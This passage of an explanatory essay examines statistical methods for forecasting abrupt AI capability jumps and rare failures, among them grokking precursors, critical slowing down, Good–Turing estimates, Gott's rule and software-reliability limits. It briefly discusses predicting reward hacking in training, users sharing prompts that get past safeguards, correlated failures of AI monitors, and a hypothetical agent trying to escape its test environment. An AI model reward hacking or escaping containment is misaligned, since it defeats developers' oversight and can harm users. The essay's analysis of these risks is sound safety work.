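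A causal link doesn't guarantee an early warning, though. *Induction heads* are parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. They form during the same short period of training in which the model gets much better at using a long context. When a design change made them easier to form, the improvement came earlier, which is good evidence that they cause it. But a developer who watched them form would have had little advance warning of the improvement.

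A more general problem is that Nanda and colleagues had to analyse the finished network to learn what to measure. A developer who expects a new ability does not yet have a network with that ability to analyse. Barez and colleagues say that nearly all the evidence for early warnings from inside networks is retrospective in this way, and that nobody has shown that the numerical findings from grokking apply to training large language models.

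Some researchers have looked for signs that don't depend on the task. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) measures how much the result of two training updates depends on their order. On a test in which networks translate commands into sequences of actions, 12 of 13 runs ended in grokking, and the measure spiked beforehand in 11 of those 12. The time between the spike and the jump was 53% to 97% of the total training time up to the jump.

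That range makes the timing of the jump hard to forecast. If the spike comes at step 1,000, the jump could follow anywhere from about step 2,100 to step 38,000. The lead depended strongly on the *learning rate*, the size of each training step, so a developer with earlier runs at the same rate could narrow the range. The paper also fits a formula for the lead, but its result is too long for the slowest runs. It gives a lead of about 140,000 steps, while those runs took only about 115,000.

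The experiment also cannot show how often the spike is a false alarm, because only one run did not grok. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) tested the same measure and two others on arithmetic tasks that do and do not lead to grokking. The three measures could not distinguish the two groups in advance, although the size of the spike did separate them in retrospect.

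### Prediction from fine-tuned smaller models

Snell and colleagues tried to predict when a language model would first do better than chance on a test, using only models that still did no better than chance. They relied on *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further on examples of one task. After fine-tuning, weaker models (those with a higher pretraining loss) begin to improve on the task, and fine-tuning on more examples extends this to even weaker models.

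Their method has four steps:

1. Take copies of a small model saved at different stages of training, and fine-tune each on several different amounts of data.
2. Describe each amount's results with a flat line that turns upwards at a loss E, the point of emergence.
3. Fit a curve to the way E changes with the number of examples D, of the form E(D) = k(log D)^a + C.
4. Extend the curve down to the handful of examples that an ordinary prompt contains, which gives the predicted E for a model without fine-tuning.

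They fitted the curve to models with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. They counted a prediction as successful if it was within 0.1 units of the true loss. To find out how far ahead the method works, they removed the strongest of the small models and repeated the fit. The table gives the largest lead at which the prediction succeeded. The lead is the training compute of the first model past the point of emergence, divided by that of the strongest model used in the fit. The last column converts this ratio to time, assuming a developer's training compute grows fourfold every year.

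| Test | Lead in training compute | Lead in time at fourfold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 4.3× | 13 months |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9× | 12 months |
| CoLA (grammar) | 2.3× | 7 months |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 1.9× | 6 months |

These are the best cases. On GSM8K, one prediction failed even though another made further ahead succeeded, which Snell and colleagues attribute to noise. They also cite OpenAI forecasts that extended to 1,000 times more compute, but only for tasks on which models had already begun to improve.

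Snell and colleagues also made a forecast that they could not check. Meta's Llama 2 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, solved almost none of the problems in a difficult programming test. The method predicted that models of the same kind would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. The loss of a 325-billion-parameter model would be only 0.15 units below that of the 70-billion model. At that scale, an error of 0.1 units, which would still count as a successful forecast, corresponds to an almost threefold difference in model size.

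The method assumes that later models follow the same path as the small ones. Snell and colleagues warn that it may fail for models with a different design or training method, and that fine-tuning on one task may not reveal abilities that combine many skills. Reasoning models, which came out at about the time progress sped up in 2024, differ from their predecessors mainly in their training after pretraining, so a forecast based only on pretraining loss would have missed the difference. Within one family of models, the method still provides the most practical of the precursors, because a developer can use it without knowing how the ability works.

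### Critical slowing down

A marble at the bottom of a bowl rolls back after a small push. If the bowl becomes shallower, the marble takes longer to return, and if the bowl becomes flat, it doesn't return at all. Ecologists and climate scientists call the longer recovery *critical slowing down*. They usually can't push the systems they study, so they look for slow recovery from random disturbances.

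Let x be the system's distance from its resting level. The simplest model is a first-order autoregression,

x(next) = φx(now) + ε,

where φ is the share of the distance that remains after one observation and ε is a new disturbance with variance s². If φ stays constant between 0 and 1, the variance V of x settles at a fixed value. Because the new disturbance is independent of x,

V = φ²V + s², which gives V = s²/(1 − φ²).

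Multiplying the first equation by x(now) and taking the average gives φV. Dividing by V gives φ, the correlation between one observation and the next. As φ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance rises from 1.33 to 5.26 times s², so a forecaster should see both the variance and the correlation go up.

How early she sees this depends on the type of tipping point. In the simplest type, called a *fold*, a stable resting state and an unstable one move toward each other until they merge and vanish. Near a fold, the recovery rate is proportional to the square root of the remaining distance to it. If φ is 0.5 when the approach begins, the signs develop as follows.

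| Share of the way to the tipping point | Correlation φ | Variance (multiples of s²) | Observations needed to halve a disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 1.33 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 0.61 | 1.60 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 2.82 | 3.2 |
| 98% | 0.90 | 5.26 | 6.6 |

Most of the warning comes in the last tenth of the approach to a jump, and a large random disturbance may trigger the jump before then.

Short records make the rise in φ even harder to detect. The standard error of φ estimated from n observations is about √[(1 − φ²)/n]. If the forecaster compares two stretches of 20 observations, the full rise from 0.5 to 0.9 is about 1.8 standard errors. With 100 observations in each, the rise over the first half of the approach is about one standard error. Epoch AI's index has only 18 overall records since GPT-4, which is too few for a single stretch of 20. A training run, by contrast, can supply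 thousands of measurements.

### Transitions without a warning, and warnings without a transition

Dylewsky, Kéfi and colleagues (2025), in *Neural models for prediction of spatially patterned phase transitions*, explain that critical slowing down generally accompanies simple tipping points such as folds. Variance and correlation are less reliable warning signs in systems with spatial patterns, such as patchy desert vegetation.

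Noise can also push a system into a new state when its old state has not become less stable. In that case, there is no slowing down to detect beforehand. In 2010 Peter Ditlevsen and Sigfús Johnsen examined a detailed Greenland ice core for signs of lost stability before the abrupt warmings of the last ice age. They ruled out an approaching tipping point and concluded that random fluctuations had probably caused the warmings, which would make them very hard to predict.

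A system can also jump without slowing down first if outside conditions change too fast. If someone slides the bowl slowly, the marble follows, but above a certain speed it goes over the rim. The bowl keeps the same shape throughout, so tests of the marble's stability at each position would show no decline.

A false alarm can also occur when the disturbances grow, because s² and V then rise together although φ has not changed. In *Echoes Before Collapse*, Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch (2025) tested this on six simulated systems, with 300 simulations of each under two conditions. In one, the system approached a tipping point, and in the other only the noise grew for a while. In most of the systems, the variance distinguished the two conditions no better than chance. A forecaster who also checks the correlation can avoid this mistake.

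Babazadeh Maghsoodlo and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise *flickering*, in which noise pushes a system back and forth between two states before it settles in the new one. In the simulations, the network did much better than variance. On real data, it detected flickering in two records of the body temperature of dormice about to hibernate and one record of the ancient African climate, but missed it in two other dormouse records.

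Detectors of this kind may also fail on a new system. Dylewsky and colleagues trained theirs on various combinations of three simulated systems. The detectors did well on the systems they were trained on, but on the others, some did almost as well and some did no better than chance. It is similarly uncertain whether a detector trained on small networks would work on a large language model.

Choosing which records to study can also create misleading warning signs. In 2012 Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings simulated systems whose stability never changed, so any collapse was due to chance. The simulations that collapsed showed warning signs more often than the rest. A chance collapse requires a run of disturbances in the same direction, and such a run looks like the slow recovery of a system losing stability. Studying only past collapses can therefore turn up warning signs even where no forecast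 was possible.

A sign that comes before most jumps may still rarely be followed by one. Overlooking this resembles the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the chance of the evidence given guilt with the chance of guilt given the evidence. Suppose that a jump follows 1% of the periods a developer monitors, and that a sign appears before 90% of jumps but also in 20% of the other periods. Of 1,000 periods, nine will have both the sign and a jump, and 198 will have the sign alone. The chance of a jump after the sign is then 9/207, or about 4%, but a study of jumps alone would show only the 90% figure.

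### The date of an Atlantic collapse

The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm surface water north and returns cold water at depth. Models suggest that it could collapse, but continuous direct measurements go back only to 2004. In 2023 Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen instead used sea surface temperatures in the northern North Atlantic, recorded since 1870, and found that both the variance and the correlation had risen. Assuming that the circulation was approaching a fold at a steady speed, they estimated that it would collapse around 2057, with a 95% interval from 2025 to 2095.

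In 2024 Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues applied the same kind of estimate to other stand-ins and data sets, and handled the gaps in old measurements differently. The estimated dates ranged from 2050 to 8065. They also questioned the assumption of a steady approach to a fold. Ships took few measurements in the 19th century, and a change in the number of measurements can alter the variance and correlation of the record even if the ocean stays the same.

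A rough calculation shows why the predicted date of collapse is so sensitive to estimation error. For a fold approached at a steady speed, the square of the recovery rate falls linearly and reaches zero at the tipping point. With one observation a year, the recovery rate is −ln φ. Suppose that φ was 0.50 fifty years ago and is 0.60 now. The squared rate has fallen from 0.48 to 0.26, so it should reach zero in about 59 years. But if the forecaster estimates today's φ from 100 observations, the standard error is 0.08. Lowering the estimate by one standard error puts the collapse about 400 years away, and raising it by one puts the collapse 22 years away. This range doesn't include the uncertainty about whether the record measures the circulation at all.

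The evidence that stability has fallen may therefore be worth acting on even when the predicted date of a collapse is not. Ben-Yami and colleagues showed that the historical data cannot be used to predict when a collapse would happen, but they did not rule one out.

### Do neural networks slow down before they jump?

Several papers apply the theory of tipping points to grokking but disagree about what kind of transition it is. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) tracks an entropy that falls as a network comes to rely on fewer directions of variation. It predicts how many training steps remain before the jump from the gap between this entropy and a threshold, and describes the result as consistent with critical slowing down.

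The prediction explains about 54% of the variation in the remaining time. The fit uses 1,428 points, but they are far from independent because they come from only ten seeds, and all are from runs that did grok. The study reports an average warning of about 12,000 steps, counted from when the prediction first came within 20% of the true value. A developer could not identify that moment without already knowing when the model would grok.

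The paper's formula is not evidence of slowing down either. It makes the remaining time proportional to the gap raised to the power 1.65, which implies that the entropy falls faster and faster as the jump approaches. Critical slowing down concerns recovery from small disturbances, so a researcher could test for it by slightly disturbing the network's parameters at intervals and measuring how long training takes to undo each change.

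*Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) also treats grokking as a critical transition. It uses correlations among the *gradients*, which determine how training changes each parameter. Its measure identifies when the transition occurs, which helps explain what happens at the jump but does not by itself give a warning.

*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proposes the opposite mechanism, in which a network stays trapped in a poor but stable state until random variation in training pushes it out. If this is right, there may be no slowing down before the jump. A developer could still estimate the chance of a jump in the next thousand steps, but not exactly when it would happen. In this theory, the logarithm of the average wait is proportional to the batch size (the number of examples used in each update)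 divided by the learning rate. If a batch of 100 leads to an average wait of 1,000 steps, a batch of 200 at the same learning rate would lead to one of about a million, ignoring a constant factor. The theory comes from a simplified, linear network, and the paper reports only preliminary results for other networks.

Truong and Truong (2025), in *Entropy Collapse*, study models trained repeatedly on their own output, which can lose variety until they produce almost the same thing every time. They claim that this collapse happens without slowing down beforehand because it is discontinuous. But discontinuity alone doesn't rule out slowing down, since a fold is also discontinuous and does show it.

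Their own equations also contradict the claim. In their model, each round of training multiplies a small departure from full variety by (1 − β)/T, where β is the share of outside data and T is the *temperature*, a setting that makes the model's choices more random as it rises. This multiplier is φ in the autoregression. With 5% outside data, φ is 0.5 at a temperature of 1.9, about 0.9 at 1.06, and 1 at 0.95, where the collapse begins, so recovery does slow down as the temperature falls toward that point. They may still be right that monitoring would fail in practice, because noise can set off the collapse early, and in one case they cite, the collapse took only five to nine rounds.

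The word "critical" has another meaning in some of this literature. In *Critical dynamics governs deep learning*, Vock and Meisel (2025) examine 80 image classifiers and find that the more accurate ones are closer to a balance at which signals neither die out nor explode as they pass through the network. This balance is a good operating condition for a finished network and does not imply that the network is about to change.

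Barez and colleagues cite a more direct approach for failures that develop during training. It uses diagnostics such as how varied the model's outputs are to predict *reward hacking*, in which a model finds a way to earn high scores in training while its answers get worse for people. Given one random case that later led to reward hacking and one that did not, the approach assigned the higher risk to the first 82% of the time. If the predicted risks in the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 80% of the cases that lead to reward hacking would also flag about a third of the others. That could be accurate enough to decide when to look more closely, but not to stop a training run without other evidence.

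### Threshold crossings and extreme losses

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, tries to connect tipping points with extreme-value theory. He supposes that a system is safe while some control variable α stays below a threshold α_c, and jumps to a harmful state above it. The variable might be training compute or the intensity of attacks on the system, and it varies randomly. The loss Y is zero below the threshold and depends on α above it. His theorem states that, for large y,

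P(Y > y) = P(α ≥ α_c + η(y)),

where η(y) shrinks to zero as y grows. If so, a developer could limit the chance of an extreme loss by limiting the chance of crossing the threshold.

As y grows, the right-hand side approaches the chance of crossing the threshold, which is a fixed positive number. If the loss is always finite, the left-hand side must approach zero. The two sides can match only if every crossing causes an infinite loss.

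Later in the proof, Perrier instead assumes that the loss increases with the distance past the threshold, so η(y) grows with y rather than shrinking. The equation is now correct, but it only restates the assumption that a larger loss requires a larger α. Suppose the loss is proportional to the distance past the threshold and the chance of crossing is 1%. The table gives the chance that α reaches twice the threshold for three possible distributions of α.

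| Distribution of α | Chance of crossing the threshold | Chance of reaching twice the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, with mean zero | 1% | 1.6 in a million |
| Exponential | 1% | 100 in a million |
| Heavy tail, with ξ = 0.5 | 1% | 2,500 in a million |

Changing only the tail of the control variable α changes the chance of a large loss by a factor of about 1,500. Perrier accepts that this tail may take different forms, so the theorem does not establish that losses have the heavy tail he describes. Finding the distribution of losses would still require knowing the distribution of α.

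The proof gives a more definite answer in one case, where the damage is greatest just past the threshold and smaller further on. Extreme losses then occur only when α lands in a narrow band above α_c, and the losses have a heavy tail for almost any distribution of α that can land there. But this case reverses the inequality in the theorem. It would also mean that a system pushed far past its threshold does less harm than one barely over it, which is hard to believe of training compute or attacks.

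In every version, the forecaster needs to know what α is, where its threshold lies and how likely α is to come near it. Perrier leaves the choice of α open. Training compute is a poor candidate for a random variable because developers set it, often higher than anyone has before. If a developer knows both the variable and its threshold, as with the temperature and the share of outside data in Truong and Truong's model, she can keep the variable a safe distance from the threshold without estimating a tail probability.

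## Events with no precedent in the record

A developer can keep a variable away from its threshold only if she knows which variable to watch, and she usually doesn't know this for an event unlike anything in her record. According to Grace (2020), a study of jumps in the history of technology, explosives went from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful over about a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. An analyst with a complete list of older explosives could have fitted a tail to it and estimated the chance of one 2.5 times as powerful as TNT, which would have been a larger event of a known kind. The nuclear bomb was a new kind of event because it released energy from atomic nuclei instead of chemical bonds.

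Tail models apply only to larger events of a known kind, because they extrapolate from exceedances that existing mechanisms produced. If a chatbot has only written text, the tail of its risk scores may indicate how bad its worst answer will be, but not what it might delete once someone connects it to a company's files. Even after an event, it can be unclear whether it was of a known kind. The 2021 heatwave, for example, may or may not have belonged to the same population as earlier heatwaves.

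A few results about the unseen need almost no model.

### The chance of a new record

Suppose a forecaster has n observations and is about to make one more. If the n + 1 values are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable, then the largest is equally likely to be in any position. Barring ties, the chance that the new observation sets a record is therefore

1/(n + 1).

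For any distribution, with or without a heavy tail, the chance that at least one of m further observations beats the record set by the first n is m/(n + m). With 1,000 test queries and a million later uses, that chance is 99.9%. A developer should therefore expect users to get a worse answer than any she saw in testing, but she can't use this rule to estimate how much worse.

Exchangeability also implies an expected number of records in a series. The first observation is always a record, the second is one with probability 1/2, the third with probability 1/3, and so on, which gives an expected total of about 5.6 records for 149 observations. Of Epoch AI's 149 models, 17 set a record, which is far too many for chance. Capability scores are not exchangeable, because newer models tend to be better.

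Risk scores from a frozen model on randomly chosen queries are closer to exchangeable, but they stop being so once users learn from one another. If people share the prompts that get past a model's safeguards, later queries will be more dangerous than earlier ones, and 1/(n + 1) will be too low an estimate of the chance that the next score exceeds all n earlier ones.

### Kinds not yet seen

A safety team may want to know how likely the next incident report is to describe a kind of failure nobody has reported before. Suppose it has sorted 1,000 reports into kinds, 30 of which occur exactly once. Take any report out of the pile and treat it as the latest arrival. It would have been new only if no other report is of its kind, which is true of 30 of the 1,000. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next report is of a new kind is this share:

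(number of kinds seen exactly once)/n = 30/1,000 = 3%.

Good published the method in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing, who had devised it while breaking the Enigma code.

The estimate assumes independent draws from a fixed distribution, and it is fairly rough even when that assumption holds. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case mean squared error at about 0.61/n for n reports, so with 1,000 reports the typical error is up to 2.5 percentage points. The true probability also varies from one sample to another. A bound quoted in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) implies that, with 1,000 reports, the true probability has less than a 5% chance of being more than 5.5 percentage points above its average.

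Errors of this size make the estimate useless for a one-in-a-million catastrophe, and a better formula cannot fix this in general. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) points out that a method that always answered "zero" would eventually look accurate, because the share of unseen kinds shrinks as the sample grows. A stricter standard requires the ratio of the estimate to the truth to approach one, but no method can meet it for every distribution.

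Software testers have tried the estimate on a large scale. In *fuzzing*, they feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs and record which parts of its code each one runs. *STADS* (2018) treats these parts like species in an ecological survey. An undiscovered bug also counts as an unseen species, so the chance that the next input exposes an undiscovered bug can't exceed the chance that it reveals any new species.

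*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) shows that the usual estimate can be badly wrong when new things arrive together. In its hypothetical program, 99 runs leave four parts of the code visited exactly once. The hundredth run enters a rarely used branch and raises that number to 1,021. The usual estimate divides this number by the number of runs, so it jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, which cannot be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one such part. There are three, so the estimate is 3%. On real programs, the median error of this version was one fifth that of the usual estimate. A safety team could do the same with incident reports, counting 40 strange failures from one faulty update as a single discovery.

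Inputs that adapt cause the opposite and more dangerous error, which is to understate the risk. Many fuzzers keep the inputs that reached new code and vary them, so their chance of finding a particular bug rises over time. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for a fixed distribution then understate the risk substantially. A tester who trusted them might stop when the campaign still needed to run orders of magnitude longer. People who attack a chatbot adapt in much the same way, by building on prompts that almost worked. A new version of the model may also fail in ways that were impossible for the old one, and reports on the old version cannot reflect those failures.

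The team also has to decide what counts as a kind. If it sorts its 1,000 reports into ten broad kinds, it may find none that occurs only once and estimate a zero chance that the next report will be of a new kind. With 500 narrow kinds, the estimate could be 30%. In both estimates, a new spelling mistake counts as much as a new way to cause a disaster.

### How long a trend will last

In 1993 the physicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule for predicting how long something will last from its age alone. If the observer arrives at a random moment in its life, there is an even chance that she is in the first half, and so that the remaining time is at least as long as the time so far. More generally, for something of age t,

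P(it lasts at least another Yt) = 1/(1 + Y).

Gott had used the idea on a visit to the Berlin Wall in 1969, when he predicted that it would stand for between 2.66 and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later. The tendency of things with a long past to have a long future is called the *Lindy effect*.

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about claims that AI progress must soon level off, proposes this rule as the default for anyone who treats AI as a mystery. A seven-year-old trend should last about another seven years, with a 22% chance (2/9) of ending within two. But the post also describes the seven years as what to expect "on average", which is a different rule. Ord (2023) explains in *The Lindy Effect* that the median and mean remaining time cannot both always equal the age. Under Gott's formula, the median equals the age and the mean is infinite. If the mean equals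 the age, the chance that a trend lasts another Y times its current age falls to 1/(1 + Y)², and the chance that the AI trend ends within two years rises to 40%.

The starting date matters as much. The post suggests waiting for as long as it has been since the trend last changed shape. If Epoch AI is right that progress sped up in April 2024, the present trend was two and a half years old in October 2026, and Gott's formula gives a 44% chance of another change, in either direction, within two years.

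Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, objects to the rule itself. He agrees that a random moment is equally likely to fall anywhere in a thing's life, but only while the observer doesn't know its age. Once she learns the age, she should rule out all shorter lifespans and otherwise keep her prior beliefs. Gott's formula then follows only from a prior in which the probability of a total lifespan T is proportional to 1/T², which describes someone who knows of no relevant time scale. For a one-month-old baby, the formula gives a 2.5% chance of death within a day, which is absurd because we know how long people live.

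Ord describes a case more favourable to the rule. Suppose that something has the same chance of ending in every period, but nobody knows that chance. Each period it survives is evidence that the chance is small. Laplace showed that if all values were equally likely at first, the probability that it ends in the next period, after n survivals, is 1/(n + 2). The median number of further periods is then about n, so the rule holds even though the thing is not getting sturdier. However, if the chance cannot be below some minimum, the effect eventually fades.

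A rule that uses only an AI trend's age ignores other things forecasters know, such as roughly how long companies take to build a data centre and what it costs. The rule is most useful as a check on someone who is sure that a trend will end this year but can't explain why.

### Jumps in the history of technology

When an event has too little history of its own, forecasters often estimate its probability from its frequency in a *reference class*, a set of past cases they treat as similar. The choice of class can change the estimate a lot. In 1996, the Chicago White Sox had not won baseball's World Series since 1917. Gott's formula, applied to the length of that drought, gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005. Caves calculated a 26% chance by assuming that each of 30 clubs was equally likely to win each year. The White Sox won in 2005, but one result can hardly settle which class was better.

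For sudden jumps in AI, an obvious reference class is jumps in other technologies. The research group AI Impacts looked for these in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) and measured each jump by how many years early it came. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If it now reaches 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts called a discontinuity of at least 100 years large and one between 10 and 100 years moderate. It also called a discontinuity robust if, in the researchers' judgment, the new point clearly departed from the past trend.

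Across 38 trends, they found ten events that caused large and robust discontinuities.

| Event | Measure | Approximate size (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | The same | 1,335 |
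| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a bomb across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Power per weight of explosive | 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a bomb across the Atlantic | 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

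Another 53 events caused smaller or less certain discontinuities. Five were moderate but robust, and the other 48 departed from trends that were too unclear to make the departure remarkable.

How far ahead of trend an event appears depends on which curve the analyst extends. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts had no long record of all ships, so it used the Royal Navy's largest warships as a stand-in. If their size was growing exponentially, the *Great Eastern* was 400 years early. But a hyperbola fit the warships better, and on that curve the ship was only 11 or 13 years early, depending on the measure of size. Even an infinitely large ship could not have been much earlier than that, because the hyperbola reached infinity in the late 1860s. The better-fitting curve then failed completely as a forecast, since on many measures nobody built a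 larger ship for forty years.

The size of a jump in AI depends on the choice of baseline, as the slope ratio did. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's o1-mini was nearly two years ahead of the slow trend after GPT-4, but about seven months ahead of the trend for the whole period before April 2024. Both figures are far below AI Impacts' ten-year minimum. The index now rises by about 15 points a year, so a model would have to gain about 150 points in one release to meet that minimum, more than seven times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. AI Impacts' figures are therefore a poor guide to the jumps that most AI forecasters have in mind.

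The estimated probability of a jump depends on whether past jumps are counted per year or per data point. AI Impacts reports an average of 0.001 large, robust discontinuities per trend per year, and also that 1.4% of new data points produced one. Epoch's index gets about five new records a year, so its chance of such a jump is 0.1% a year by the first rate and about 7% by the second. Both rates are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers picked trends they expected to contain jumps.

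The individual cases are more useful than the average. Grace argues that someone could have predicted the missile's jump. A ballistic missile has to travel at thousands of miles an hour to cross an ocean at all, and rockets were gaining speed faster than aircraft were. A forecaster could have seen the jump coming from the record of short-range rockets, though not from the record of Atlantic crossings. Aircraft had also been improving for years before they had the range to cross the Atlantic in 1919. A forecaster who worries about a jump on one measure should therefore look for a technology that is still too limited to register on that measure but is improving faster than the technologies that do.

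### Treating the next break like earlier ones

In *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2006) allow for new breaks in a trend, whereas most forecasts assume there won't be any. They divide a record at its past change points and treat the trend in each segment as a draw from one common distribution. They estimate the chance of a new break in each future period from how long past segments lasted. Their forecast is an average over futures with and without breaks, with the trend after each new break drawn from the same distribution. This method forecast US Treasury bill rates better than a range of alternatives.

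Suppose a capability index is rising by 15 points a year, with a 25% chance that the rate changes at the start of the coming year. Past rates suggest that a new one would average 12, with a standard deviation of 6. The expected rise is

0.75 × 15 + 0.25 × 12 = 14.25 points,

barely different from 15. The possibility of a break, however, adds a standard deviation of about 3.3 points that an ordinary extrapolation leaves out. So the main effect of the method is to widen the interval.

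Someone forecasting AI progress has little data for estimating such a model. Epoch AI's scores from December 2021 to December 2025 contain perhaps one break. If breaks occur independently at a constant rate, one break in four years gives a 95% confidence interval from one every nine months to one every 158 years. A single break also gives almost no information about how large other breaks might be.

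She could use data from other technologies. AI Impacts found that the record for superconducting temperature went from rising 0.41 degrees a year to rising 5.7, a slope ratio of 14. The ratio was 8 for airspeed and 2.4 for the growth rate of book production after the printing press. The AI acceleration of 2024 had a smaller ratio, 1.85, but the other examples come from a search for dramatic cases. The method also relies on the next break resembling earlier ones, so it can allow for another change of pace but not for a new kind of event.

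### What testing alone cannot show

Aircraft engineers have faced a related problem for decades, because they have to vouch for software whose failure would be catastrophic and has never happened on that aircraft. Butler and Finelli described the problem in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A typical requirement is that the chance of failure during a ten-hour flight be at most one in a billion. A system that just meets it fails on average once every ten billion hours. Engineers testing one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once. Even then, a single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

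Even if reliability keeps improving with each repair, finding the remaining bugs can take too long. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli examined, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, 23 repairs would bring a system that handles ten inputs a second to the required level, but the last bug would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years. The extrapolation also assumes that repairs keep working equally well, but retraining a neural network to remove one failure can introduce others.

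Redundancy raises a similar problem. Suppose three separately written programs each fail on one input in 100,000, and the system follows the majority. If they fail independently, two will be wrong together about three times in ten billion. If just 1% of each program's failures come from a cause that all three share, the majority will be wrong once in ten million inputs, over 300 times as often. To find such shared causes by testing, engineers must wait for joint failures, which are as rare as the event they want to rule out. A developer who multiplies the error rates of several AI monitors faces the same problem.

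Butler and Finelli allow one exception. If a system makes only one decision a day and engineers can test each decision in a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure in testing falls to 1.32 years. Some AI systems may fit this description, but a chatbot used billions of times a day does not.

The main reply is that testing can be combined with other evidence. Suppose inspection and mathematical proof leave engineers 90% sure that a program contains no fault of a certain kind, and they then run 5,000 tests without a failure. A fault that often causes failures would probably have shown up in the tests, and one that very rarely causes them adds little risk. The risk is greatest if the fault causes a failure about once in 5,000 uses. Even then, the chance of failure on the next use is only about eight in a million, compared with 200 in a million using the same tests and Laplace's prior.

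Most of that improvement comes from the 90%, which the engineers have to justify by other means. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, concluded that combining evidence in this way raises the reliability that engineers can demonstrate, but not enough to meet the most extreme requirements. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, later described the levels that anyone can justify scientifically as "relatively modest". The position is worse for a large language model, because nobody has proved that such a model is free of dangerous behaviour on all inputs, and few developers would claim to be 90% sure of it.

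### Grading forecasts of rare events

If testing can't establish a very low probability, someone has to judge it, and it would help to know whose judgment to trust. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and another at 10%. Five years pass without one. The first expert gave this a probability of 0.99⁵, or 95%, and the second 0.90⁵, or 59%. The evidence therefore favours the first by a factor of only

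0.95/0.59 ≈ 1.6.

An observer who initially trusted the two forecasts equally should now be 62% confident in the first. It would take about 31 years without a catastrophe for the evidence to favour the first by a factor of 20, and by then AI systems would have little in common with those the experts were discussing. A single catastrophe would favour the second by a factor of ten.

Grading many related forecasts together is much faster. If the experts made the same predictions about serious failures for each of 100 separate systems, one prediction would imply about five failures in five years and the other about 50. This assumes that the systems fail independently, but they may not if all 100 run on the same underlying model.

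Gott tested his own rule in this way, and the results show that forecasts can be well calibrated but of little use. He made predictions for the 44 Broadway and off-Broadway plays that were running when his paper appeared. By 2016, 42 had closed, all within his 95% intervals. About 94% of the terms of 313 world leaders also ended within their intervals. But the top of each interval is about 1,500 times the bottom. Ord shows that the rule's estimates will be too high as often as they are too low for any distribution of lifespans, including human lifespans, for which the rule is very inaccurate.

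Grading forecasters is more informative on cases where they disagree. Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his physics department, picked the six that were over ten, and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would not live to twice its age. Gott declined. All six died early enough that Caves would have won every bet. Gott's rule gave that outcome a one in 64 chance, while anyone who knows dogs would have thought it nearly certain. These six well-chosen cases distinguished the two views far better than five quiet years distinguished the views of the experts on catastrophe.

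Trend forecasts offer similar opportunities because they come due every year. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of official forecasts of solar power, which repeatedly predicted that its growth was about to level off and were repeatedly wrong. Successive forecasts from the same office share their mistakes, so ten of them are not ten independent failures, but a run of errors in one direction does reveal a bias. (The post chose its examples to make this point and did not look for trends that levelled off on schedule.)

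For catastrophes, the nearest equivalent is to grade forecasts of the steps that would lead to one. Suppose an expert thinks that an AI agent tries to leave its test environment in 10% of runs, that 10% of attempts succeed, and that 10% of escapes would cause serious harm, which implies harm in one run in 1,000. A thousand runs in a simulated environment would test her first estimate on 1,000 cases, her second on about 100, and her third on only about ten. She could do well on the first two steps and still be wrong about the last. Likewise, a tester can run enough queries to check a fitted tail's return level for one query in 20,000, but hardly enough to check it for one in a billion.

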